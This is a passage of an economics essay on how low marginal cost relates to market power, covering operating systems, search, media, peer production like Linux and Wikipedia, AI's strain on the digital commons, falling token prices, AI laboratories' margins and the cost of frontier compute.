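In all three markets, low marginal cost allowed one seller to serve everyone, but it doesn't explain why buyers wanted the same seller, because the losers had low marginal costs too. IBM could copy OS/2 as cheaply as Microsoft could copy Windows, and a song that sold one copy cost no more to duplicate than a hit.

The causes differed by market. In operating systems, the main cause was the network effect between users and developers, which was strong because each application had a high fixed cost. In search, Google first won on quality, and defaults then kept many people from trying anything else. User data probably mattered less than the court believed, at least for a rival as large as Bing. The fixed cost of building a search index may also have kept companies out, but the experiment didn't measure that effect. Among creators, the main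 causes were the audience's limited time and its tendency to follow the crowd. Among platforms, habit and purchased libraries mattered more.

The leaders lost ground mostly to new kinds of product. Smartphones took ground from Windows, which OS/2 and Linux had failed to do, and streaming replaced the downloads that Apple had dominated. Piracy offered almost perfect copies of music for free and halved the record industry's revenue, but the largest record companies survived.

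There are exceptions. Google overtook AltaVista with a better version of the same product. Craigslist, a website with mostly free classified advertisements, took a large part of American newspapers' income simply by being cheaper. Newspapers had no stock of applications or default setting to protect their classified advertising. Seamans and Zhu (2014), in *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, estimate that Craigslist saved advertisers about $5 billion between 2000 and 2007.

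These markets are also famous because they became concentrated, so they show how low marginal cost can coexist with lasting power, but not how often it does.

| | PC operating systems | Web search | Media |
|---|---|---|---|
| What became nearly free | Another copy of the system | An answer to another query | Copying and distribution, and later much of production |
| What stayed scarce | Applications | Default positions and users' experience of rivals | Attention and the rights to popular works |
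| What concentrated the market | Network effect between users and developers | Better results, then defaults; data and fixed costs to an uncertain extent | For creators, limited time and imitation; for platforms, habit and purchased libraries |
| What weakened the leaders | Smartphones and web applications | Chatbots, only slightly by 2025 | Streaming, self-publishing and piracy |

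## Peer production: Linux, Wikipedia and their limits

Linux runs much of the computing that people don't see, though it never took many desktop users from Windows. Carter and Hermansen (2026), in *Celebrating 35 Years of Linux*, count 4 billion Android devices, more than 200 million servers and all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers running Linux. Linux began in 1991 as a hobby project, and no company owns it. In peer production, many contributors make shared goods like this without a firm directing them or a market paying them per unit. If people could make frontier AI models this way, the cost of training would have much less effect on who holds power.

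### Why volunteers sometimes outperform firms

The legal scholar Yochai Benkler gave the best-known explanation of Linux's success in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm* (2002). He started from Ronald Coase's theory of why firms exist. Buying every piece of work on a market is expensive because someone has to find a supplier, agree on a price and enforce the contract. A firm avoids some of these costs by having managers tell employees what to do.

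Both methods require someone to describe the job and the worker in advance. Benkler thought this worked badly for creative tasks, because people differ greatly in what they do well and usually know their own abilities better than a manager does. In a peer project, people choose their own tasks. A programmer whose printer keeps failing can fix the fault herself without anyone having to know beforehand that she could.

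Volunteers work for enjoyment, reputation or the hope of a better job. These motives are often too weak to sustain months of unpaid work, but they may be enough for an hour. An encyclopedia that takes 30,000 hours to write would require 3,000 hours each from ten people, but only one hour each from 30,000 people.

Benkler concluded that a project's total cost doesn't limit peer production. What matters is whether the work has three properties:

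- It is modular, so people can make the parts independently and at different times.
- Most of the parts are small, which he calls fine granularity.
- Joining the parts is cheap, including the cost of finding and rejecting bad work.

A NASA project had all three properties. Volunteers marked craters on pictures of Mars, often for only five minutes at a time, and software averaged different people's marks. Novels are much less suitable, because each chapter depends on the others. Benkler did not expect volunteers to replace firms in general.

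### How Linux meets the conditions

Linux is modular, so a programmer can usually improve the software for a sound chip without touching the part that stores files. Contributions also vary in size. According to *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026), 2,141 developers made 14,344 changes to the version released in February 2026, an average of fewer than seven each, though the most active developer made 459. Of the developers who first contributed between 2019 and mid-2022, 36% never contributed to another version.

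Maintainers, each responsible for part of the system, join the pieces together. They check the changes and pass the good ones to Linus Torvalds, who started Linux and decides what goes into the official version. His power is limited because anyone who disagrees can copy the code and continue without him. The GNU General Public License (GPL) guarantees this right. It also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the modified code on the same terms, so no contributor can turn everyone's work into a private product.

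Few contributors are still volunteers. In Corbet's figures, people known to have no employer made 3.9% of the changes, and people whose employer was unknown made another 9.8%. Intel's employees made 11.1% and Google's 7.7%.

Companies can save themselves work by giving code away. A company that changes a free program for its own use has to redo that work whenever a new official version appears, unless the project accepts the change. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), in *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*, describes a Linux Foundation survey in which organisations kept an average of 86 private versions, each needing about 60 hours of work per release. That comes to more than 5,000 hours, some of which other people would do if the changes were in the shared code. The incentive is real, though the figures may exaggerate the savings because they are self-reported and the foundation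 promotes open source.

Linux is therefore now largely a collaboration among companies that each want a good operating system and don't want a competitor to own it.

### How Wikipedia meets them

Wikipedia still depends on unpaid editors. They had written 65 million articles by 2026, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026). A reader can correct a date in less than a minute, and a mistake in one article does not damage the others. Combining contributions takes little effort because an edit usually appears immediately and anyone can undo it. Editors share a norm of neutrality and settle most disputes among themselves, although a small number of administrators can block people who refuse to cooperate.

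Wikibooks, Wikipedia's sister project for textbooks, had a similar system and could draw on many of the same volunteers. But by 2005 it had produced very few usable books, most of them largely the work of one person. Benkler, in *The Economics of Social Production*, a chapter of his 2006 book *The Wealth of Networks*, attributes this to the size of the tasks. A textbook has to be consistent throughout and often has to follow a state's guidelines, so even the smallest useful contribution takes a lot of time. A South African project made more progress on school science books, but it relied on a core group of graduate students who recruited people and assigned the work.

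### What free software is worth

Nobody pays for a copy of free software, so its value barely appears in economic statistics. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated in 2024 what replacing it would cost. Wladawsky-Berger (2024), in *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software*, explains that they used scans of software at tens of thousands of firms and of nearly nine million websites to identify the free packages companies use. They then used the number of lines in each package to estimate the hours needed to write it, and multiplied the hours by programmers' wages.

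If c is the cost of writing a package and n is the number of firms that use it, the two values they calculated are

cost of rewriting everything once = sum of c over all packages

cost if each firm rewrites what it uses = sum of c × n over all packages

The first value was about $4.15 billion, ranging from $1.2 billion to $6.2 billion depending on the assumptions. The second was $8.8 trillion, ranging from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. The second is about 2,100 times the first, which implies that roughly 2,100 firms use the average package, when packages are weighted by cost. Neither value includes operating systems, according to *The $9 Trillion Value Of Open Source*, so the value of Linux is additional.

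Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, objects to the larger value, $8.8 trillion, arguing that if free software disappeared, most companies would buy a replacement instead of each writing their own. In an appendix to the original study, the researchers considered this case, with one firm rebuilding the software and selling it, and got only $177 million. That seems too low as a long-run price, since it wouldn't cover the $4.15 billion needed to write the software. But Whitacre is right that companies would not have to spend $8.8 trillion. That figure mainly measures how much duplicated work sharing avoids.

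The study also found that about 3,000 developers, or 5% of the contributors, created 96% of the larger value. A small core of people evidently writes most of the widely used code, and the many small contributions that Benkler emphasised add to their work. These core developers have little economic power, even though thousands of companies need their code. The licences let anyone copy it, so the developers can't charge for access or refuse it to a company they dislike.

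### Who gained power from free code

Free software made it cheaper to start a company almost anywhere. A founder can download an operating system, a database and a web server that would once have required expensive licences. The Open Logistics Foundation cites research by Wright, Nagle and Greenstein, who linked open-source activity in a country to the creation of new technology companies there.

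But established companies did not all benefit equally. In *Open Source Software and Firm Productivity*, Nagle (2019) found that free software made firms more productive only if they already had complementary capabilities, as Teece's theory of complementary assets would predict.

Google had such an asset in phones. In *Peer Production and Cooperation*, Benkler writes that Android was able to overtake Apple's iOS because Google made it free software. But customers wanted Google's app store, which was not free software. To get it, manufacturers had to install Google's search engine and browser, and agree not to sell phones running versions of Android that Google hadn't approved. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for these and related restrictions. A court later reduced the fine slightly.

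Cloud companies benefited from a gap in the GPL. A company that distributes a modified program must share its changes, but one that runs the program on its own servers and sells access to it doesn't have to, because that doesn't count as distribution. Other free licences don't require sharing at all. Amazon, for example, sold a cloud version of the free search program Elasticsearch in competition with its developer, Elastic. Elastic tightened its licence in 2021 to prevent this, and Amazon then continued developing the last free version under the name OpenSearch. The right to copy had prevented Elastic from controlling the code, but Amazon could use that right far more effectively than a small company without data centres.

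Linux dispersed control of the software itself, because no company can raise its price or withdraw it. But the companies that owned app stores and data centres gained power over other people. This is good evidence that power moves to whoever owns what stays scarce.

### Why a training run is hard to share

Training a frontier model fits Benkler's conditions badly. Volunteers can't write a few thousand parameters each and put them together, as they can with encyclopedia articles. At every step of training, many machines process different pieces of data and combine their results into one set of corrections to the whole model. The next step depends on the corrected model.

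Suppose volunteers tried to train a 70-billion-parameter model on their home computers in this way. At four bytes per parameter, each machine would have to send 280 gigabytes of corrections after every step. Over a connection that uploads 100 megabits a second, each upload would take more than six hours. For a run of 100,000 steps, the uploads alone would take about 70 years. In a data centre, much faster cables connect the machines.

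The machines behind frontier AI are also expensive. Benkler wrote in 2006 that peer production depended on individuals owning the equipment they needed. He called it a "felicitous happenstance" that ordinary computers had become cheaper to build than "massive supercomputers" that served people through simple terminals. Frontier AI looks much more like the supercomputer arrangement, with a few companies owning huge machines and selling access to them.

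Quality control is also harder than in Linux, where a maintainer can read and test a change before accepting it. A false correction in a training run is a long list of numbers, and its effect on the finished model may not be obvious. The project can give the same work to two volunteers and compare their answers, but that doubles the computation.

Most capable open-weight models therefore come from companies that give them away, and users usually can't reproduce them. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI. It requires developers to describe their training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included this information.

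This matters most when a company stops publishing. If Red Hat abandoned Linux, other programmers could keep improving it from the source code. Users of an abandoned model can fine-tune it, but they need someone else to pay for another training run to get a much better one.

Peer production still works well for many tasks that support AI models. Programmers share the software that trains and runs models, and volunteers can collect data in small pieces. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori from donated recordings, under a licence that keeps those recordings with their communities. This spreads power over a language that large companies had little commercial reason to serve, though speech models are much cheaper to train than frontier models.

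### Training over the internet and with public money

Some projects have tried to remove the obstacles to shared training. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over ordinary internet connections between data centres on three continents. Each group of machines worked alone for 100 steps before exchanging corrections, and sent each correction in one byte instead of four. These changes reduced the traffic about 400-fold. The same reduction would cut the home computers' 70 years of uploading to about two months.

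So slow connections may not be a permanent barrier. But each group of machines used for INTELLECT-1 had eight Nvidia H100 chips and cost a few hundred thousand dollars, far more than a home computer. In 2025 another company, Nous Research, began training a 40-billion-parameter model over the internet. These methods make it easier for the owners of several small data centres to combine them. That would widen the group that can train models, but it would still exclude most individuals.

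Governments can also pay for open models. In Switzerland, public institutions trained a model called Apertus on a public supercomputer and released the weights, the data and the training code. This resembles Hotelling's solution for the bridge, where the government pays the fixed cost and everyone can use the result. It isn't peer production in Benkler's sense, because the institutions used paid researchers and central planning.

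A common rule of thumb makes it possible to compare the size of these efforts:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Compared with Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, trained over the internet | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | about 1/600 |
| Apertus, publicly funded | 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | about 1/6 |
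| Llama 3.1, trained by Meta | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 4 × 10²⁵ | 1 |

The Swiss project came surprisingly close for a small country, but Meta had released the comparison model a year earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K3 of 2026 has 40 times as many parameters as Apertus. A group of larger countries could afford a model nearer the frontier, but they would have to keep paying for new ones and would probably have to buy the chips from Nvidia.

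### What AI does to the commons

AI companies trained their models on Wikipedia, free software and the rest of the public internet. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, compares this to the enclosure of England's common land, when wealthy landowners turned shared fields into private property, mostly between 1600 and 1800. He cites an estimate that paying people to produce the training text would cost more than everything else involved in making a model. Yet little money goes to the people who wrote it. The largest sum he mentions is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors.

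The estimate doesn't show that the writers could have demanded such a sum. A model would be almost as good without any one person's text, so each of them has practically no bargaining power. Copying Wikipedia also leaves it in place, whereas enclosure took the land away from the villagers. The greater danger is that people stop contributing. Benkler worried that volunteers would lose interest if someone else profited from their work, and thought this might explain why AOL's unpaid discussion-board moderators left. But he noted that this didn't seem to happen in free software, where some people had made billions without driving the others away.

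Fewer people are visiting Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported in October 2025 that human visits over the previous few months were about 8% lower than a year earlier. Gizmodo's *AI Is Killing Wikipedia’s Human Traffic* explains that the decline became visible after the foundation improved its method of telling people from bots. Similarweb, a web analytics company, estimated that visitors fell 23% over the three years to March 2025 (cited in UTS, 2025). Bots viewed Wikipedia's pages more than 88 billion times in 2025, according to the Pew Research Center.

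AI summaries in search results explain part of the decline. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that University of Washington researchers estimate the summaries reduce Wikipedia's visits from search engines by about 5%, though Google disputes the measure. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports that the foundation fears fewer visitors will mean fewer new editors and donors. That is plausible because most editors were readers first, but falling traffic doesn't prove that it has happened.

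Wikipedia's licence lets AI companies copy its text for free, so the Wikimedia Foundation can't charge for the articles. It can charge for fast, reliable access to its servers, and companies including Google and Meta now pay for this. The foundation also slows down some bots whose operators don't pay.

Programming forums have suffered much more. The number of questions asked each month on Stack Overflow, the largest of them, fell from over 200,000 in early 2014 to fewer than 4,000 in December 2025. The decline began long before ChatGPT, and many users blamed unfriendly moderation. To isolate the effect of AI, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese forums, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where it was less useful at the time. They estimated that ChatGPT had reduced posting by about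 25% within six months. A programmer who asks a chatbot may get a faster answer, but nobody else can read it. The company that runs the chatbot can keep the conversation and learn from it, so knowledge that would once have been posted publicly becomes private data.

AI also reduces the work of producing a contribution more than the work of checking it. Wikipedia's editors now spend time checking large amounts of AI-written text, according to a Guardian article summarised by the Ukrainian site InternetUA in October 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data, had the same problem with reports of security flaws. By mid-2025 only about one report in twenty described a real flaw, and many of the rest were AI-written. He stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026 to discourage bad ones. But skilled researchers using AI had also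 sent him lists of real faults, which led to dozens of repairs. AI can reduce a maintainer's work if the person using it checks the results first.

Some maintainers have lost income as well. Tailwind Labs gives away a popular tool for designing websites and sells related products, which customers used to discover while reading the tool's online documentation. AI models can now write code for the tool without anyone visiting those pages. The company's founder, Adam Wathan, laid off three of his four engineers. In January 2026 he said that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by nearly 80%, although more people were using the tool than ever.

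Tailwind may be an extreme case. In a Linux Foundation survey published in November 2026, 72% of commercial open-source companies said AI had helped them on balance. They ranked brand and trust above code as their main competitive advantage, but a volunteer who maintains a little-known package does not have a brand to sell.

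## How close to zero the marginal cost is

Every answer from an AI model uses chip time, but the cost can be tiny. Winning Health, a Chinese medical software company, ran 2,993 medical tasks through one of its own models on two Nvidia chips. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) puts the hardware cost of the whole test at 34 cents, about a hundredth of a cent per task. A large team of AI agents, by contrast, can use thousands of dollars' worth of tokens in a day.

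### How fast token prices have fallen

Du gets the 600-fold price drop by comparing two models. OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020, and Google charged $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. The drop between those dates is equivalent to the price halving about every six months.

The size of the price drop depends heavily on which models one compares. In March 2026 Du collected the prices of 318 models on OpenRouter. The median model cost $0.27 per million input tokens, which would make the drop from GPT-3's price about 220-fold. The most expensive, OpenAI's o1-pro, cost $150, more than twice as much as GPT-3.

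Du also fitted curves to 60 prices from 2020 to 2026, sorted into three tiers. The half-life of a price is the time it takes to halve:

price after t years = starting price × (1/2)^(t ÷ half-life)

| Tier | Number of prices | Half-life | Fall per year | Share of price variation the curve explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 23 | 1.10 years | 47% | 19% |
| Mid | 25 | 1.55 years | 36% | 31% |
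| Flagship | 12 | 3.59 years | 18% | 3% |

A single curve fitted to all 60 prices has a half-life of 1.32 years, which implies that prices fell only about 20-fold over the whole period. All the curves fit poorly, and the flagship curve explains so little of the variation that Du doesn't regard flagship prices as steadily declining. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for instance, cost $75 per million input tokens when it came out in February 2025, about 30 times as much as GPT-4o.

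Another problem is that Du assigned models to tiers partly by price, with economy models below $0.50 and flagships above $5. If a company cuts the price of its best model from $6 to $4, the model may move to the middle tier, in which case the cut won't show up as a fall in flagship prices.

More recent prices show the same mixture of cuts and expensive new products. Du listed Anthropic's Claude Opus at $15 per million input tokens. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research company Sacra, lists Opus 5.5 at $4, but a more capable model, Fable 5.1, at $10.

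### The price of a given level of performance

A token from a 2026 model is usually worth more to buyers than one from 2020 because the newer model can do more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore estimates how quickly the price of a fixed level of performance falls. Its *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

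Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges that this series leaves out reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and is probably distorted by companies tuning their models to the tests. The newer estimate is that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of "very roughly" 5–10 each year. At that rate, the cost would fall 125-fold to 1,000-fold over three years, compared with less than sevenfold on Du's curve for economy models.

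Epoch AI's main example uses FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Each token must therefore have cost about three times as much, so anyone looking only at token prices would have wrongly concluded that solving these problems had become more expensive.

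This is one example over eight months, and Epoch AI is cautious about the general trend. Many cheap models are made by distillation, and these tend to do better on tests than in ordinary use. Models below a certain size also probably can't do long, varied tasks at all, so the decline may slow.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that a given level of performance was rapidly getting cheaper, but that the cost of running a frontier model rose. Much of the progress on advanced tests had come from using more expensive models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, higher spending accounted for roughly half of the measured progress.

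### What an answer costs the seller

All these figures are prices, which can be quite different from the seller's costs. A model reads a customer's request in one pass, but it writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip has to read the whole model from memory. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) gives this as the reason Anthropic charges five times as much for the tokens Opus writes as for those it reads.

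The seller can spread this cost by answering many customers at once, because one reading of the model then serves all of them. When Winning Health raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48, the cost of its test fell from 89 cents to 34 cents, though beyond 48 the answers came too slowly. A popular model therefore costs less per answer to run than an unpopular one of the same size.

The cost also depends on what else the seller could do with the machine. Zhuang and colleagues estimate that owning the type of chip they used costs about $0.79 an hour, of which only $0.08 is electricity. Cloud companies charged between $2.82 and $5.64 an hour for comparable computing power. At the speed of the 34-cent test, this gives three very different costs for the same work:

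| Situation | Cost of one chip per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The owner has an idle chip and pays only for electricity | $0.08 | $0.02 |
| The owner counts the purchase price and maintenance too | $0.79 | $0.16 |
| The seller rents the chip | $2.82–5.64 | $0.57–1.13 |

The last row can also apply to owners. If someone else would pay $2.82 for an hour on the chip, an owner who uses that hour to answer customers gives up $2.82. This opportunity cost is the true cost of the answers, even though the owner never receives a bill for it. For an AI laboratory, the best other use may be training its next model. So the marginal cost is close to zero when machines are idle, but 35 to 70 times higher when other people are waiting to use them.

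Scarcity explains only part of the gap between owning and renting. The $0.79 leaves out the server, network and staff, which a cloud company has to pay for. It also assumes the chip is always busy. At 70% use, each useful hour would cost $1.13.

### Markups and subsidies

A seller can charge more or less than any of these costs. DeepSeek sold its reasoning model R1 for $0.55 per million input tokens while OpenAI charged $15 for o1, and Du concluded that OpenAI's price reflected market power. If reasoning were inherently expensive, he argued, nobody could profitably charge $0.55. But he doesn't show that DeepSeek made a profit. PitchBook points out that a seller may cut its price because its costs have fallen or because it is accepting a smaller margin, possibly a loss.

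Du also attributes almost all of the fall in prices to better software and model design rather than cheaper chips. He calculated this share by subtracting the effects of other causes, so it may include the effect of shrinking markups.

In Du's sample of 18 models, those that cost twice as much to train had prices about 35% higher. Sellers may be passing on the cost of training, or larger models may just cost more to run. The relationship is much weaker among models from the same company.

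Subscriptions separate price from cost even further. For a Claude subscriber who pays $20 a month, the marginal price of another question is zero, up to a limit, although Anthropic still has to run the model. Subscribers who rarely use the service help pay for those who use it all day.

### What the accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI show

Company accounts give a better idea of the margin than price lists do. Anthropic's third-quarter results, filed with the U.S. securities regulator on November 2, 2026, show that it spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. This was 58% of its revenue, up from 48% in the previous quarter (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*).

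This does not mean that Anthropic's margin on running its models was 42%. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*, notes that the company's compute spending also covers training, and Sacra warns that revenue per dollar of compute "does not establish a gross margin". It does give a lower limit, however:

margin over compute = 1 − (share of compute used for customers × compute spending ÷ revenue)

The margin would have been 42% if Anthropic had used all of its compute to serve customers, and 71% if it had used half. So its prices were, on average, at least 1.7 times what it paid for the compute behind its answers. These figures leave out other costs of serving customers, such as support staff.

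Prices were therefore some way above the level that Bertrand competition would produce. In the second quarter they even covered Anthropic's training costs at the time, and the company made an operating profit of $974 million. As recently as early 2025, by Lorica's figures, Anthropic earned only 40 cents for every dollar it spent on compute.

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute bought at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without the donation charges, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic also estimated that price cuts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million from one quarter to the next, yet revenue still grew by 47%.

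The short-term compute matters more for marginal cost because Anthropic bought it after running out of cheaper machines. An additional customer therefore cost the company more than its average costs suggest. Anthropic said the short-term compute cost "significantly more" than compute under its long contracts, but didn't give the difference. If it cost twice as much, the $5.0 billion would have bought about a third of the company's computing power, and an extra hour of compute would have cost about 50% more than the average hour.

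This may reverse in the next few years. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure. If demand were weak, much of that compute would sit idle, and Anthropic could cut its prices a long way before it lost money on each extra answer.

OpenAI's results for 2025 were much worse. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. Those costs include research and training, so the $21 billion loss doesn't show that OpenAI was subsidising its users. It could still have made money on each answer it sold.

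### Why a task can cost more when tokens get cheaper

Customers ultimately pay for finished work:

cost per task = price per token × tokens per task

Suppose the price of a token falls tenfold while a typical task comes to use twenty times as many tokens.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 |
| Tokens per task | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cost per task | $0.50 | $1.00 |

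The cost per task doubles because people ask for longer or better work. A customer who is happy with the old 50,000-token version now pays only 5 cents for it, so nobody has to be worse off.

Reasoning models use more tokens because they write down their intermediate steps. Winning Health gave the same 2,993 tasks to an earlier, reasoning version of its model. That version wrote more than four times as many tokens as the newer one, and the chips could handle fewer of its requests at once, so the test cost $3.47 instead of 34 cents. It also scored lower, at 69.6 against 76.2. Since the other model was newer, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it does show that a longer answer can cost more without being better.

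Agents can use far more. An agent works in steps, such as opening a file, changing it and running a test, and before each step the model needs to take account of everything that has happened so far. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to this record and the model reads the whole record each time, then the number of tokens it reads over n steps is

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1,000 × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

A 10-step task requires 55,000 tokens, and a 100-step task requires about 5 million, or 92 times as many. Sellers charge less for text the model has already processed, which reduces the effect on cost, but cost can still grow faster than the length of the task.

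In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had used 210 million tokens in 21 hours while searching biological data, and that their work had helped identify an enzyme system. At the list price of Opus 5.5, that many tokens would cost an outside customer $840 if the agents had only read text and $4,200 if they had only written it, before any discount. That is very little for a piece of biological research, but it is not close to zero.

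Agents also fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the customer needs 1/p attempts on average:

cost per completed task = (cost of running the model + cost of checking the result) ÷ p

Suppose a programmer spends $5 worth of time checking each attempt. A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $12 per completed task. A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds one time in five costs $25.50. Even if the second model were free, each completed task would still take $25 worth of the programmer's time. The marginal cost of usable work can therefore stay well above zero as long as someone has to check it.

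### What longer reasoning could do to competition

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent progress makes running models a lasting expense. His argument concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. According to Epoch AI's summary, this training mainly helps a model make good use of longer outputs, so the user has to pay for those outputs each time they use the model.

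Ord's main evidence was a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. Letting the model reason 100 times longer raised its score on a mathematics exam from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, a gain roughly half as large. By his calculation, gaining the full 60 points through training would take two such increases, or 10,000 times more compute. Epoch AI agrees that longer reasoning is often the more efficient way to solve problems that a model can already solve some of the time. But it doubts Ord's exact figure, because he based it on a few points from charts without numbers on one axis, and because newer training methods have probably done better. It also expects the burden on users to shrink as a given capability gets cheaper.

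Longer reasoning makes quality depend partly on running costs, which can loosen Shaked and Sutton's limit on the number of sellers. This is an inference, since these studies didn't examine how longer reasoning affects competition.

Suppose a quick contract review costs 10 cents to run and a thorough one costs $20. The thorough review is worth an extra $5 to a small importer and an extra $500 to a bank. If both reviews sold at cost, the importer would choose the quick one and the bank the thorough one. Because buyers no longer agree on which is the better deal, the market has room for sellers of both.

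A single laboratory could still sell both by letting customers choose how long its model reasons. The market would support more firms only if some rival were better or cheaper at one kind of work, such as a firm with a small model that handled simple contracts at very low cost.

A weaker laboratory can also make up for a smaller training budget by running its model longer. Suppose a task is worth $20 to a customer and the leader's model can do it for $2 of compute. If no other model can do the task, the leader can charge nearly $20. Now suppose a rival's weaker model can also do it if it runs four times as long, at a cost of $8. The leader can keep every customer by charging just under $8, but its margin falls from almost $18 to less than $6. If the leader has no spare machines, the rival also gets the customers that the leader can't serve.

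This only works for tasks the weaker model can eventually do. Epoch AI points out that more reinforcement learning also lets models do some tasks they couldn't do before, however long they ran. For those tasks, whether a laboratory can compete at all still depends on how much it has spent on training.

Higher running costs also narrow the percentage gap between small and large sellers' average costs. In the earlier example of a model that costs $1 billion to train, a firm with half the sales had an average cost of $2.50 per million tokens instead of $1.50, or 67% more. If running costs were $5 instead of $0.50, its average would be $7 instead of $6, or only 17% more. The smaller firm could overcome that with a modest advantage elsewhere, such as cheaper electricity or a better product for one industry. But a firm with few customers can't fill its chips with simultaneous requests, so its running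 costs may be higher too.

Longer reasoning may also divide users by how much they can pay, though this is again an inference. A student and a billionaire get the same results from the same Google search, because Google doesn't sell better results. But customers can often get a better answer from the same AI model by paying for it to run longer. If the pattern in OpenAI's chart held for other work, each tenfold increase in spending would add about 30 percentage points to the chance of success. Someone who could spend $100 on a problem would solve it 80% of the time, compared with 20% for someone who could spend $1.

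Du similarly worries that the most capable models could become tools for the wealthiest users. Falling costs should help poorer users catch up. If a given capability gets 5 to 10 times cheaper every year, the $100 answer will cost $1 to $4 in two years. That is good enough for someone who wants to understand a medical report, but less help to someone in a lawsuit whose opponent can pay for the better analysis now.

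## Compute: the cost of the frontier and who owns the machines

An AI laboratory needs machines for experiments and training as well as for serving customers. It has to pay for the experiments and training before it has anything to sell.

### What it costs to reach the frontier

AI labs usually keep the size of their training runs secret. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. That limit is about two and a half times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024. According to a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pre-training.

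The cost of such a run can be estimated from the price of chip time. Nvidia's H100, the chip that researchers use as a standard unit of compute, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that, the run takes

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of 400,000 H100s to 1.7 million during that year. If it averaged about a million, OpenAI paid a little under $2 per chip-hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs $140 million at $2 an hour and $210 million at $3.

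The largest models probably cost more. In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the model Anthropic has postponed until January 2027 will need about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would cost $2–3 billion at the same prices.

These sums are small compared with Anthropic's total spending. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's third-quarter compute bill at a yearly rate of nearly $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Ten runs at $200 million each would use 5% of $40 billion.

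Much of the rest goes to research, for which Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource". Laboratories need machines for experiments, reinforcement learning and producing synthetic data, which is training material written by other models, as the Chinese technology site 机器之心 explains in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Many experiments fail, so a laboratory must run many of them. A thousand tests, each 1% the size of a $200 million run, cost $2 billion, ten times as much as the run. If half of Anthropic's $40 billion served customers and $2 billion paid for final runs, $18 billion a year would be left for research.

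For a new laboratory, the cost of research is a bigger obstacle than the cost of serving customers. A laboratory can rent more machines as it wins customers, provided machines are available, but it has to pay for experiments before it has customers. Sutton's race to spend more may therefore be mainly a race to spend on research, with the final training run fairly cheap.

The leading laboratories also reserve machines years ahead. Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion, which would take more than 22 years at its third-quarter rate of spending, or about two and a half years if that spending kept growing fourfold a year. Such commitments make sense only for a company that expects extraordinary growth, and they can leave fewer machines for others to rent.

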